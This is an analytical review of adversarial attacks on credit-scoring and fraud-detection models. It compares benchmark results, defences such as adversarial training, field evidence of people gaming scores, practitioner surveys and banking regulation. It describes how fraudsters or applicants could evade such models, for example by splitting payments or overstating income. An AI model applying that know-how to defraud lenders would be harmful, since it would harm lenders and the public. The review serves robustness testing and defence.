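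The low count on IEEE-CIS depends on which fields the mask treats as fixed. Zeng and colleagues use a mask they call conservative, which fixes internal fields. But some internal fields in a payment system change when the payment does, as Melo and colleagues showed with spending totals at Feedzai. For example, a fraudster who splits one payment into three raises the card's hourly payment count without editing it directly. A mask that fixes such counts can make the model look safer than it is.

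The 2,832 successes are about a tenth of the loans in the test set. The published tables do not separate defaulters classified as good borrowers from good borrowers classified as risky, and only the first kind of error would cost the lender money.

### How the rules changed the ranking of models

CAPGD needs gradients, which XGBoost does not have, so Zeng and colleagues compared model types with Square Attack. The ensemble in the table averages the predictions of XGBoost, the neural network and a logistic regression. Larger areas are better.

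| Test | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, unconstrained | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| IEEE-CIS, filtered | 0.432 | 0.548 | 0.516 |
| LendingClub, unconstrained | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.139 |
| LendingClub, filtered | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.367 |

On IEEE-CIS, filtering reverses the ranking of the models. The neural network ranks first under the unconstrained attack and last after filtering. On LendingClub, XGBoost ranks first under the unconstrained attack, and the ensemble ranks first after filtering. On the other two datasets, XGBoost ranks first in both cases.

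The reversal is real, but it is weaker evidence about robustness than it seems. The neural network's filtered areas are almost identical to its clean ones, so the filtered ranking is probably close to a ranking by ordinary performance. If so, the comparison is between performance on clean data and performance on impossible records. Zeng and colleagues did not run Square Attack with repair or a mask, so the benchmark does not show which model type would do best against a fraudster who submits valid payments.

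The evidence on trees is thin, and their apparent advantage over the neural network may depend on the attack. On LendingClub, Square Attack changed XGBoost's answer on about 290 loans and the neural network's on about 2,800. On CCFD, XGBoost's area was 0.774 under Square Attack but 0.002 under HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump has no built-in budget, so it may have made larger changes. Zeng and colleagues ran it on only some datasets and seeds because of the computation it needs.

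### Adversarial training and clipping

Zeng and colleagues also tested two ways to defend the neural network against the repaired and masked attack. The first, adversarial training, mixed CAPGD examples into the training data. The second, clipping, limited every numerical field to within three standard deviations of its mean before the data entered the model.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping |
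|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

Clipping had no effect on LendingClub and worsened results on the other two datasets. An attack that moves each field by a tenth of a standard deviation rarely pushes an ordinary value past the limit of three standard deviations, so clipping almost never counters it. However, it reduces genuine extreme values, and an unusually large payment can be one of the best signs of fraud.

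Adversarial training helped on all three datasets. The gain on LendingClub is surprising because the defended model scored higher under attack (0.316) than the undefended model did on clean loans (0.308). An attacker can always leave a loan file unchanged, so a strong enough attack never raises a model's score. Either the training also improved the model on ordinary loans, or the ten-step attack missed changes that would have worked. Zeng and colleagues do not report the defended model's score on clean loans, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

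The ensemble scored 0.030 on IEEE-CIS and 0.093 on Sparkov, far below the single network. Averaging several models is therefore not a dependable defence, although Zeng and colleagues present these figures as a comparison between models, not as a test of a defence.

They acknowledge that three seeds may be too few for data as unbalanced as CCFD and that their budget does not represent money or effort. They also leave the stronger attacks CAA and MOEVA for later work. The search is also short, at ten steps, so there could be more valid attacks than the benchmark found, especially where it found few.

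### Training on one attack and facing another

FraudBench trains and tests with the same attack, which is the easiest case for a defence. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) pairs each training attack with each test attack. The study covers peer-to-peer lending, in which individuals lend to each other through a website. It uses 396,030 LendingClub loans and three kinds of model: logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer for tabular data.

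The gradient attacks were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and DeepFool. They altered only defaulted loans, to make them look repaid. They could change four fields: income, debt-to-income ratio, the balance on revolving credit such as cards, and the share of the credit limit in use. Salt-and-pepper noise, which needs no gradient, set some of these fields to their lowest or highest value and swapped the loan's purpose or the applicant's ZIP code. It altered both repaid and defaulted loans.

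Without a defence, the transformer caught 75.9% of defaults on clean data, 65.6% under FGSM and PGD, and 50.5% under DeepFool. In a test set of about 62,600 loans, it missed about 3,100 more defaults under DeepFool than on clean data.

The next table gives the transformer's ROC AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen defaulted loan as riskier than a randomly chosen repaid one. Guessing would give 0.5. The training data for each defended model was 80% clean and 20% attacked.

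| Trained on | Clean test | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean data only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| a mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

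Training on either FGSM or PGD protected fully against the other and helped somewhat against DeepFool. Training on any of the three gradient attacks did not help against noise, where the defended models scored between 0.858 and 0.864 and the undefended one scored 0.864. Training on noise did not help against the gradient attacks. Training on the mixture came first or close to first in every column, and Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend it when a lender does not know what attackers will try.

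The scores near 0.98 should not count as evidence of robustness. Like the FraudBench figure for adversarial training, they are higher under attack than on clean data. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD shift the fields by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. Because the attacks altered only defaulted loans, the model could identify defaults by recognising the shift. This would be less reliable with real applicants, since those who repay also round up their income.

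The logistic regression results suggest a further problem, because the model trained on FGSM examples had a higher ROC AUC under FGSM (0.947) than on clean loans (0.898). On a linear model, FGSM finds the most damaging change within an L∞ budget, and that change always makes a default look safer. If the attack had targeted the defended model, the AUC could only have fallen or stayed the same. Unless the code contains an error, the altered loans must therefore have come from an attack on another model, presumably the undefended one.

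Read this way, the grid shows how well a retrained model withstands tricks that worked on its predecessor, which is useful because applicants may share them. It does not show how well the retrained model would withstand direct attacks.

The budget is also hard to interpret. Niewzwaag and colleagues rescaled each field to run from 0 to 1 and allowed changes of 0.1, a tenth of the field's range. Incomes in the file average $74,000 but reach $8.7 million, so a tenth of the full range is $870,000. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed some implausible values first but do not give the cut-offs. In a LendingClub file of about the same size, which AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) used in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, the 99th percentile of income is $250,000. If that was the highest income remaining, the budget allows changes of $25,000.

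### Where the score of 0.904 comes from

Niewzwaag and colleagues report a clean benchmark ROC AUC of 0.904, which is very high for consumer loans. When they repeated the study on data from Prosper, another peer-to-peer lender, the same three models reached only 0.70 to 0.71.

The inputs to the model that scored 0.904 include the interest rate and the sub-grade, which LendingClub sets after assessing the applicant. *Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment* (2018) treats both as leaked information, and *P2P Loan acceptance and default prediction with Artificial Intelligence* (2019) leaves them out because a lender does not have them when an application arrives. An investor choosing among loans already listed on the site would have them, so using them is not always wrong.

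The test holds the sub-grade and interest rate fixed while income rises, but applicants who overstate their income do so before LendingClub grades the loan, so the lie could improve the grade as well. Sarkar and colleagues found that a model of those grades was easy to fool.

Grades and rates are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the Prosper data also included that lender's own ratings and the models still scored far lower. The ZIP codes seem a more likely cause. The row count and the shares of missing values match a practice file described in *LendingClub notebook*, which prints the file's first few records. Two of those records have the ZIP code 05113, but one is in South Dakota and the other in West Virginia, and no real ZIP code covers both. Jovian's *Keras API Project Exercise*, which has the same introduction as the notebook, warns students that the data is a special version,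 not the original.

The addresses in the LendingClub data seem to have been invented for teaching. If they were invented differently for repaid and defaulted loans, the ZIP code would reveal the outcome. Nobody has confirmed this, but the noise results are consistent with it. Noise that could swap the ZIP code lowered the transformer's score on LendingClub from 0.905 to 0.864. On Prosper, where the noise could swap the applicant's state instead, the score fell only from 0.711 to 0.708.

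A leak of this kind would inflate robustness as well as accuracy. The gradient attacks could not change the ZIP code, so a model that relied on it would keep much of its score even when an attack altered the applicant's income. On Prosper, the undefended neural network fell from 0.698 to 0.587 under PGD and to 0.545 under DeepFool, which is close to guessing. On LendingClub, it never fell below 0.87 under a gradient attack. Retraining without the ZIP code would show whether the leak explains this difference. Until then, the Prosper figures are the better guide to how fragile such models are.

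The pattern of transfer was the same on the Prosper data, where training on FGSM or PGD helped against both but not against noise. The artefact also appeared again, with the neural network trained on PGD scoring 0.822 under PGD and only 0.703 on clean loans.

### From attacks to expected loss

A risk committee may find a fall in ROC AUC hard to act on. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) therefore expresses the effect of an attack in money. The model was a neural network with two hidden layers, trained on an unnamed credit-default dataset. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), with ten steps and an L∞ limit of 0.05 on standardised fields.

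| Measure | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.735 | 0.658 |
| Accuracy | 81.3% | 74.3% |
| Calibration error | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| Expected loss | 15,070.90 | 15,841.35 |
| Loss exceeded 5% of the time | 37,375.8 | 38,141.1 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of cases | 53,813.9 | 54,191.6 |

Calibration error measures how far predicted default rates are from actual ones. Measured in notional units, expected loss rose by about 5%, and the average loss in the worst cases rose by less than 1%.

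A loan's expected loss is the probability of default times the share of the debt the lender would lose times the amount owed. If a borrower owes 10,000, has a 4% chance of default and would leave half the debt unpaid, the expected loss is 200. The attack affects expected loss only through the probability of default, and if that probability is the model's prediction, the measure can fall even when the attack succeeds. A borrower who fools the model into predicting 2% lowers the calculated loss to 100, although the borrower is as likely to default as before.

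Baviskar's attack pushed each prediction towards the wrong answer, so it made good borrowers look riskier and bad ones look safer. Since good borrowers usually outnumber bad ones, the total could rise from this alone. The 5% rise may therefore be a change in the bank's forecast rather than money lost to fraud. To estimate real losses, a tester would apply the attack only to borrowers who later defaulted, see which of them the model then approves, and add up the losses on those loans.

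Adversarial training raised the ROC AUC under PGD from 0.658 to 0.666, recovering only about a ninth of the loss caused by the attack. It improved calibration much more, reducing calibration error under attack from 0.081 to about 0.03.

Baviskar also compared explanations before and after the attack. The fields' SHAP values became less similar, and a language model's written explanations became less consistent. Baviskar suggests that such changes often come before a visible drop in ROC AUC and could serve as an early warning. The paper gives no figures for either effect. The comparison also needs both the clean and altered versions of the same file, but a lender normally sees only the one the applicant submitted.

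Other details weaken the paper. One entry in the reference list has a placeholder instead of a number, and the formula for the best decision threshold swaps the costs of the two errors. If missing a default costs ten times as much as rejecting a good borrower, a lender should reject applicants whose chance of default is above about 9%, but the formula gives 91%. Baviskar says the program finds the threshold by trying many values, so the error may not affect the results.

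### Where the studies agree and where they clash

In all of these studies, undefended neural networks got worse under attack, with the partial exception of CCFD, where no decision changed. Adversarial training helped against the attack it used and reduced performance on clean data little or not at all, whereas adversarially trained image models typically lose several percentage points of clean accuracy. The weak test attacks may partly explain why defended models look so good. They don't explain why performance on clean data fell so little. The training attacks may simply have altered too few fields to interfere much with ordinary predictions.

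The results conflict most clearly on LendingClub. Zeng and colleagues froze the fields that borrowers cannot change and still drove the model to the lowest possible score. Niewzwaag and colleagues also restricted their attack to a few fields, but ROC AUC fell by only about 0.03 to 0.05. Both used an L∞ budget of 0.1, but on different scales. For Zeng and colleagues, 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation, which for incomes in the peer-to-peer file is about $6,200, far less than a tenth of the range.

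The attack with the smaller budget for income therefore did more damage. Zeng and colleagues let the borrower change more fields, including the loan amount and the term, and their model had no suspicious ZIP codes to use, as far as the field descriptions show. The two falls also aren't directly comparable, because one is in precision-recall area and the other is in ROC AUC. Finding out how much each difference matters would require running both protocols on the same data.

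There is little to compare for tree models because only FraudBench tested XGBoost, and it used only attacks that ignored the rules or relied on filtering. Banks that use boosted trees can learn more from the exact methods of Kantchelian and colleagues or Chen and colleagues, which can apply a separate range to each field.

### How far public data resemble a lender's own

Researchers keep reusing the same few public datasets. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, cite a review in which credit-scoring papers from 2016 to 2020 used an average of 2.75 datasets. Their benchmark collects 19 public datasets covering 1.24 million loans, firms and card accounts from nine countries. They work for the company zypl.ai and declare a conflict of interest, but anyone can check their claims about the data.

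A dataset's name is not enough to identify a table, because the same loans circulate in several uploads with different columns and row counts. The two LendingClub studies, for example, use 1,340,968 and 396,030 loans. A validator who wants to compare a bank's model with a published result needs the exact file, and preferably a digital fingerprint of it. Liashkov and colleagues store a fingerprint for every dataset and reject any download that does not match.

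Some public files also contain information that was not available when the borrower applied, such as the amount recovered after a default. A model trained on these columns looks far more accurate than any lender's model could be. It may also look more robust, because applicants cannot change the amount recovered after a future default, so a careful mask would hold that column fixed.

The studies above also differ from real lending in their timing. They split their data at random, so their models trained on loans issued at the same time as the test loans. A lender may wait up to three years to learn whether a three-year loan was repaid, so it has to train its newest model on old loans. Dropping unfinished loans does not solve the problem. According to K-Dense's *LendingClub Out-of-Time Default Prediction* (2026), a software vendor's worked example, the recent loans that remain are mostly those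 that defaulted or were paid off early, so they misrepresent recent borrowers.

For robustness, the most important difference is how much the tester knows about each field. Nobody outside the original project knows what most CCFD fields mean, so a tester cannot draw up a sensible mask. Many internal fields in IEEE-CIS are just as opaque. A bank, by contrast, knows where each of its fields comes from, which ones it checks and how a new payment changes the rest.

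LendingClub's data include a field that records whether the company verified the applicant's income, but neither LendingClub study used it to limit the attack. Both studies applied masks to whole columns, so income could change for every applicant or for none. A lender testing its own model could hold income fixed for applicants whose employer had confirmed it and let it vary for the rest. The difference in robustness between the two groups would show how much protection the check provides.

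## What is known about real attackers and current practice

Laboratory attacks show what a skilled attacker could do to a model, but not whether people who want a loan or a payment approved behave like that attacker. The evidence on this comes from a field experiment, a few documented incidents and surveys of people who build or defend AI systems.

### Paying people to game a score

Phone-based lenders in Kenya score applicants by how they use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, copied this arrangement with 1,557 adults in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level. Financial regulations barred the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) a week.

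The researchers randomly assigned participants to three kinds of week:

- In control weeks, participants received a fixed payment however they used their phones. These weeks showed their natural behaviour.
- In simple weeks, the app paid for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. These weeks showed how hard each behaviour was to change.
- In complex weeks, the payment depended on a score. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the participant had a high income.

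In complex weeks, some participants learned only what the app was meant to predict. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how each behaviour would affect their payment.

To estimate costs, Björkegren and colleagues assumed that the effort of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change:

cost = ½ · c · (change)²

A higher c means the behaviour is harder to change. The last column below shows the result of this formula for ten extra actions in a week.

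| Behaviour | c (US cents) | Cost of ten extra |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 1.8 cents |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 1.9 cents |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 24 cents |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 56 cents |
| Different people who send texts | 6.04 | $3.02 |

Some of these estimates are rough. In a direct comparison, each extra cent per text led people to send 24.5 more texts, but the standard error was 16.1, so the true effect could be close to zero. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th percentile.

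The masks in the credit and fraud benchmarks treat each field as either freely changeable or fixed. The Kenyan costs suggest that most fields fall between these extremes, and that a tester can measure where each one falls.

### A rule that expects gaming

The standard scoring rule used LASSO, a method that fits weights to past data and keeps only a few of them. For high income, the rule added 0.625 shillings for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 for each text sent. The formula for costs implies that a person who knows the rule changes each behaviour by its weight divided by its c. Such a person would send about 11 fewer texts (0.395 / 0.035) and make about 1.3 more calls (0.625 / 0.48).

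Gaming damages the score because some people change their behaviour more than others, so the score partly measures skill at gaming. If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the lender could correct for this by subtracting the same amount from every score. The alternative rule's weights were set to fit the behaviour expected after people had responded. The rule cut the penalty for texts sent to 0.107 shillings and dropped texts received, but kept most of the weight on calls.

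Björkegren and colleagues measured the difference between each payment and the correct payment for the person's true characteristics. The table gives the root mean squared error, which counts large errors more heavily, across all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Built to expect gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

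Showing people the standard rule's formula raised the rule's error by 23%. When people saw the formula for the rule designed to account for gaming, that rule's error was only 9.3% higher than the hidden standard rule's and 11% higher than its own when hidden. With both formulas shown, the $0.51 gap between the rules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the gap was $0.19 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

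The gain may be smaller elsewhere. Björkegren and colleagues (2026) explain in the online appendix that they favoured characteristics for which the two rules differed enough, a criterion that was not in their registered plan. The rules were weak, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. Gaming the app also carried no risk of prosecution or a bad credit record.

### Predicted and actual damage

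The experiment also tested a prediction of how much gaming would increase the error. The prediction used the measured costs and assumed that each participant would choose the best response to the standard formula. The predicted error was $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. Gaming raised the error by $0.86, while the predicted rise was $4.12, nearly five times as much.

A laboratory attack makes a similar assumption, because it searches for the best change available. The calculation correctly predicted that the standard rule would be harmed more, and its figure for the other rule was close ($4.02 predicted, $4.13 actual). This suggests that a simulated attack may be better at showing which of two models is more fragile than at estimating how much a bank would lose.

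When participants saw the formula, 75.4% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 38.5% when they had to guess. Most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to interpret on their own, but the contrast suggests that keeping the formula secret gave some protection, at least for a few weeks.

Asking people to estimate costs is cheaper than running an experiment, but it was less accurate. The researchers asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments, and the costs implied by their answers had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs. A tester who assigns costs to attacks, as Kireev and colleagues did for home loans, should therefore treat colleagues' estimates as rough.

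Many companies rely on secrecy and regular retraining. Retraining can fail even in a simple simulation. In one, the first rule put most weight on a behaviour that was easy to fake. After people gamed it, retraining moved the weight elsewhere, people stopped faking the first behaviour, and the next round of retraining restored the original rule. Each new rule fitted the latest data well, so a validator who checked only that fit would have approved it, but it then performed badly in use.

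### Gaming outside the experiment

Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg story about a phone-based lender in Africa. A fraudster used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out which patterns of phone use won approval, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. This was a black-box attack on a system that returned only decisions, and nothing in the story suggests that the fraudster computed or needed a gradient.

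People also game official scoring rules that involve no machine learning. In an earlier version of their paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, describe two cases:

- In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who was eligible for a welfare programme. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.
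- In Indonesia, researchers added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16%, in order to appear less wealthy.

Both cases resemble a loan application with unverified income, where making a false entry takes almost no effort. A household without a flat-screen television is also not unusual, so a test for unusual inputs would miss the altered records.

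### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics and that security teams have therefore given little priority to defending against adversarial examples. They found no incident caused by an adversarial example in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures. They then examined three cases more closely.

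The first was a commercial detector of phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector classified roughly 9,000 pages as uncertain and passed them to human experts. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed these pages and found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. They examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that attackers have known for decades.

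The second was Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers and combines machine learning with other methods. The top layers block attacks at scale, such as those that need many queries. The system doesn't respond instantly, and its answer draws on several layers, so a spammer gets little feedback to learn from. A spammer could not succeed by attacking the neural network alone, because a message has to get past every layer.

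The third was a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Most attack papers measure effort by counting queries, which leaves out the working time a real attacker also has to spend.

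Researchers have rarely measured that cost. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, among 1,549 from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

Two papers by other researchers take the argument further. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines attacks described as "real-world", mostly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some of them, academics attacked a working system without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to attack it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can't see the gradients of a deployed network intrusion detector and that the detector isn't built to answer their queries,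 so the most practical attack is to change the input without using either.

### The case for worst-case tests

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without access to gradients could follow much the same strategy as a gradient attack by trying random changes and keeping the best. This search takes more trials, but it can find the same weaknesses.

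Attackers also adapt to defences. The tactics seen today are the easiest ones that currently work, so a bank that blocks them should expect different ones. Björkegren and colleagues mention a study of fish vendors in Chile, where stricter enforcement of a sales ban led vendors to learn how the checks worked and evade them more effectively. Sophisticated attacks can also become cheaper. In AutoAdvExBench, AI agents break published defences for a few dollars each, which weakens the argument that gradient attacks take too much expert time.

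This reply is sound, but only for the changes that the worst-case test's budget allows. Most of the uncertain phishing pages were unlike the training data, rather than slightly altered copies of known pages. A detector could have perfect robust accuracy within a small budget and still fail on those pages.

The Facebook case also applies to some regulated decisions better than others. A customer normally doesn't learn that a payment raised a money-laundering alert, so that system is nearly invisible. A card payment goes through or fails within seconds, so a thief can quickly see whether the last change helped. A loan applicant also learns the outcome, but each attempt takes longer and may leave a record in the lender's files. A validator can therefore set the number of queries in a black-box test by estimating how many decisions an outsider could observe.

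Apruzzese and colleagues do not dismiss research on adversarial examples, but they want threat models to describe the whole system and include costs. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. They concede that some real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

### Successes that nobody sees

Field evidence comes mostly from attacks that failed or that somebody noticed later, which can bias it. In the phishing case, the experts reviewed pages that the detector was uncertain about, meaning pages close to its decision boundary. An attack that made the detector confident that a page was harmless would not have been among the 9,000.

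*A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues) studied messages that had got past every security layer at five companies over ten months. This sample is closer to what a validator needs because it consists of successful evasions. But the study covers only messages that recipients reported, so a message that fooled both the filters and the recipient could not have been included.

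The size of the distortion depends on how much harder skilled attacks are to notice than crude ones. Suppose 100 attacks succeed, of which 80 are crude and 20 are carefully optimised. If the bank later discovers half of the crude attacks and one in twenty of the optimised ones, its records will show 40 crude attacks and one optimised attack. Optimised attacks would then make up about 2% of the recorded attacks but 20% of the successful ones.

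The table shows how this works for three decisions where the person being judged supplies the input.

| Attack | What can reveal a success | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant overstates income on a loan form | a default, or a later check with the employer | borrowers who lied and repaid |
| A thief tries variations of a payment until one passes the filter | the cardholder disputes the payment | which of the thief's changes got it through |
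| Someone shows a fake face to an identity check | an investigation into what the account was used for | accounts that nobody investigates |

Payment fraud is easier to count than overstated income or fake faces, because most victims eventually notice it on their statements. A disputed payment shows that the model made a mistake, but the bank would have to examine the earlier attempts to find out whether an attack caused it. When a borrower defaults, a lender that never verified their income cannot tell whether they lied about it or lost a job. Official test schemes for face checks can supply known fakes before a product goes into use, but they provide little information about how often such fakes turn up.

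Incident lists that include demonstrations by researchers, as the MITRE list does, can also overstate how common an attack is among criminals. Counting entries on a list is therefore a poor way to estimate the probability of an attack.

A random audit avoids much of the problem because it includes borrowers who would have repaid and never attracted attention. A lender could pick 500 approved loans at random and verify the income on each. If it found 10 false statements, it could estimate the rate at 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%. The lender would still miss forgeries good enough to survive the check, and it would not know whether the false income changed the model's decision. To find out, it could rerun the model with the correct income.

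### Surveys of practice

*The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, a conference talk (Anderson, 2021), cited a recent survey, apparently by Kumar and others (2020), in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their machine-learning models from attack. Researchers had written more than 2,300 papers on the subject in the previous six years. According to Anderson, most organisations that were worried about the problem did not know how to begin.

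In a survey that Kathrin Grosse presented at a research seminar in 2022, some practitioners answered "Why do so?" when asked whether they secured their models. They may have judged the risk to be low or never considered it, and a regulator should respond differently in each case.

The later, more detailed survey by Grosse and colleagues covered the six most studied kinds of attack. For each kind, at least some respondents used AI in a way that the assumed attacker could exploit. So none of the threat models was purely academic, even if researchers often assumed too much access. The survey describes the access attackers could have, not how often anyone used it.

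These results are all at least two years old, and some predate the widespread use of AI agents. They are better evidence of how the field developed than of how well banks or hospitals test their models in late 2026.

### What practitioners want from a robustness audit

In an October 2026 study, Owotogbe and colleagues define a robustness audit as a judgement of whether the available evidence supports a specific claim. The claim has to name the system, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions and the pass mark. For a loan model, the claim might be: "When applicants overstate income by up to 10%, the model approves no more than 5% of those it would otherwise reject." An attack test supplies evidence, and the auditor decides whether that evidence is good enough.

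The researchers first searched for publications from January 2019 to February 2026. Three academic databases returned 2,690 records, and Google Scholar added 200. The researchers screened these 2,890 records for relevance and quality, kept 74, and derived 43 requirements in 16 categories from those. They call these "meta-requirements" because each describes something any robustness audit should support, without prescribing a method.

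Owotogbe and colleagues then asked 128 practitioners to rate the 43 requirements on the list. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings, and they also gave 586 substantive comments. The researchers classed 41 of the requirements as strongly supported and the other two as supported. The comments mostly led to clearer wording, but they also led to a 44th requirement, on components and suppliers outside the organisation's control, which the practitioners did not rate.

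The extra requirement matters for a bank that buys its fraud model from a vendor, because the vendor may replace the model after the audit. The researchers had not drawn this point from any of the 74 publications, which is a good reason to ask practitioners too.

The search method probably shaped the list. Records had to mention interviews or surveys, as well as practitioners or similar groups. The researchers added these conditions to keep out irrelevant results, but acknowledge that the conditions could also exclude relevant ones. Most papers that introduce or compare attacks report no interviews, so the list may cover how to organise an audit better than how to choose an attack strong enough to make the results meaningful.

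The number of ratings also makes the agreement look more precise than it is. If all 5,504 ratings were independent, the margin of error around 81.2% would be about 1 percentage point. But each person gave 43 ratings, and someone who tends to agree will agree many times. In the extreme case, where each person gave the same answer every time, the survey would effectively have only 128 answers, and the margin would be about 7 points. Neither margin accounts for the fact that people who answer a survey about robustness audits may care more about them than their colleagues do.

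Agreement in a survey doesn't show that practitioners do what they endorse. They can easily agree that an audit should document its limits or repeat its tests after a model changes, but doing either takes staff and computing time. Because practitioners supported all 43 requirements, the ratings are also little help to a validator who has the resources to meet only ten.

Agreement also cannot show that the requirements work. Owotogbe and colleagues say that nobody has yet evaluated how effective the requirements are in real audits. Researchers could test this by giving several audit teams the same model with known weaknesses, letting half the teams use the requirements, and counting the weaknesses each team finds.

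## What rules and official test schemes require

A regulator would have to name an attack, choose a metric and set a minimum score to specify how robust a classifier must be. Only the schemes for testing face checks do all three, while the documents that apply to loans, payments and scans do little of this.

| Document | Applies to | Binding | Attack | Robustness metric | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
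| US bank guidance, April 2026 | mainly large banks | no | none | none | none |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | high-risk systems, including credit scoring | yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | adversarial examples in general | none | none |
| FDA draft guidance, January 2025 | makers of medical devices | no | evasion in general | none | none |
| AI Verify, Singapore | anyone who chooses to use it | no | Boundary Attack | accuracy before and after | none |
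| ISO/IEC 30107-3 with a certification scheme | makers of face and fingerprint checks | depends on the scheme | physical fakes, by type | error rate for each type | yes |

### US banks

On April 17, 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The SR 11-7 letter had guided model validation in US banks since 2011. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, but it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely on many models or complex ones.

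The guidance covers statistical models and most machine learning, but not generative AI, agentic AI, or fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. It therefore covers a boosted-tree loan model but not a hand-written rule that blocks payments above a certain amount, even though attackers can probe both.

The agencies write that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

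The agencies give examples of tests rather than a list of requirements. A developer might run the model on data from outside the training sample or from a later period, compare alternative assumptions, or check the quality of the inputs. More important and more complex models call for more rigorous testing. All the examples can use ordinary records, and the guidance mentions no attacks or robustness metrics. It refers to performance thresholds, but each bank sets its own.

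The 2011 guidance came closer to asking for a robustness test. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, and that version is still available as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024). It required developers to show that a model was "robust and stable". Where appropriate, banks were to use sensitivity analysis, making small changes to the inputs and checking that the output stayed within an expected range. An unexpectedly large change could indicate an unstable model. SR 26-2 does not mention sensitivity analysis.

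Sensitivity analysis is a weaker test than an attack because it doesn't search for the worst change. Suppose a payment scores 2 in the earlier toy model, whose score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b. If a validator changes one field at a time by 0.3, the score moves by 0.9 or 1.2 and the payment stays flagged. A fraudster who lowers both fields by 0.3 lowers the score by 2.1 and gets the payment through.

The old guidance did suggest varying several inputs at once, which would expose this weakness in a model with two fields. But if a model has 44 fields and each can go up or down by a fixed amount, there are 2^44 combinations, about 18 trillion, and a validator who tries a few hundred at random will almost certainly miss the worst ones.

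Even so, a validator could have presented an attack test to the bank's management as a thorough form of sensitivity analysis. The old text also listed what management should consider after a bad result: changing the model, relying on it less, limiting its use or developing a new approach. It called for banks to repeat such checks periodically and to review every model at least once a year. Banks can still do all of this under SR 26-2, but a validator seeking money for an attack test can no longer cite a sentence that calls for something similar.

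According to its *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, rescinded its counterpart to SR 11-7, its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, and a booklet on model risk in its handbook for examiners. The same bulletin announced that the agencies would ask for information on how banks use AI.

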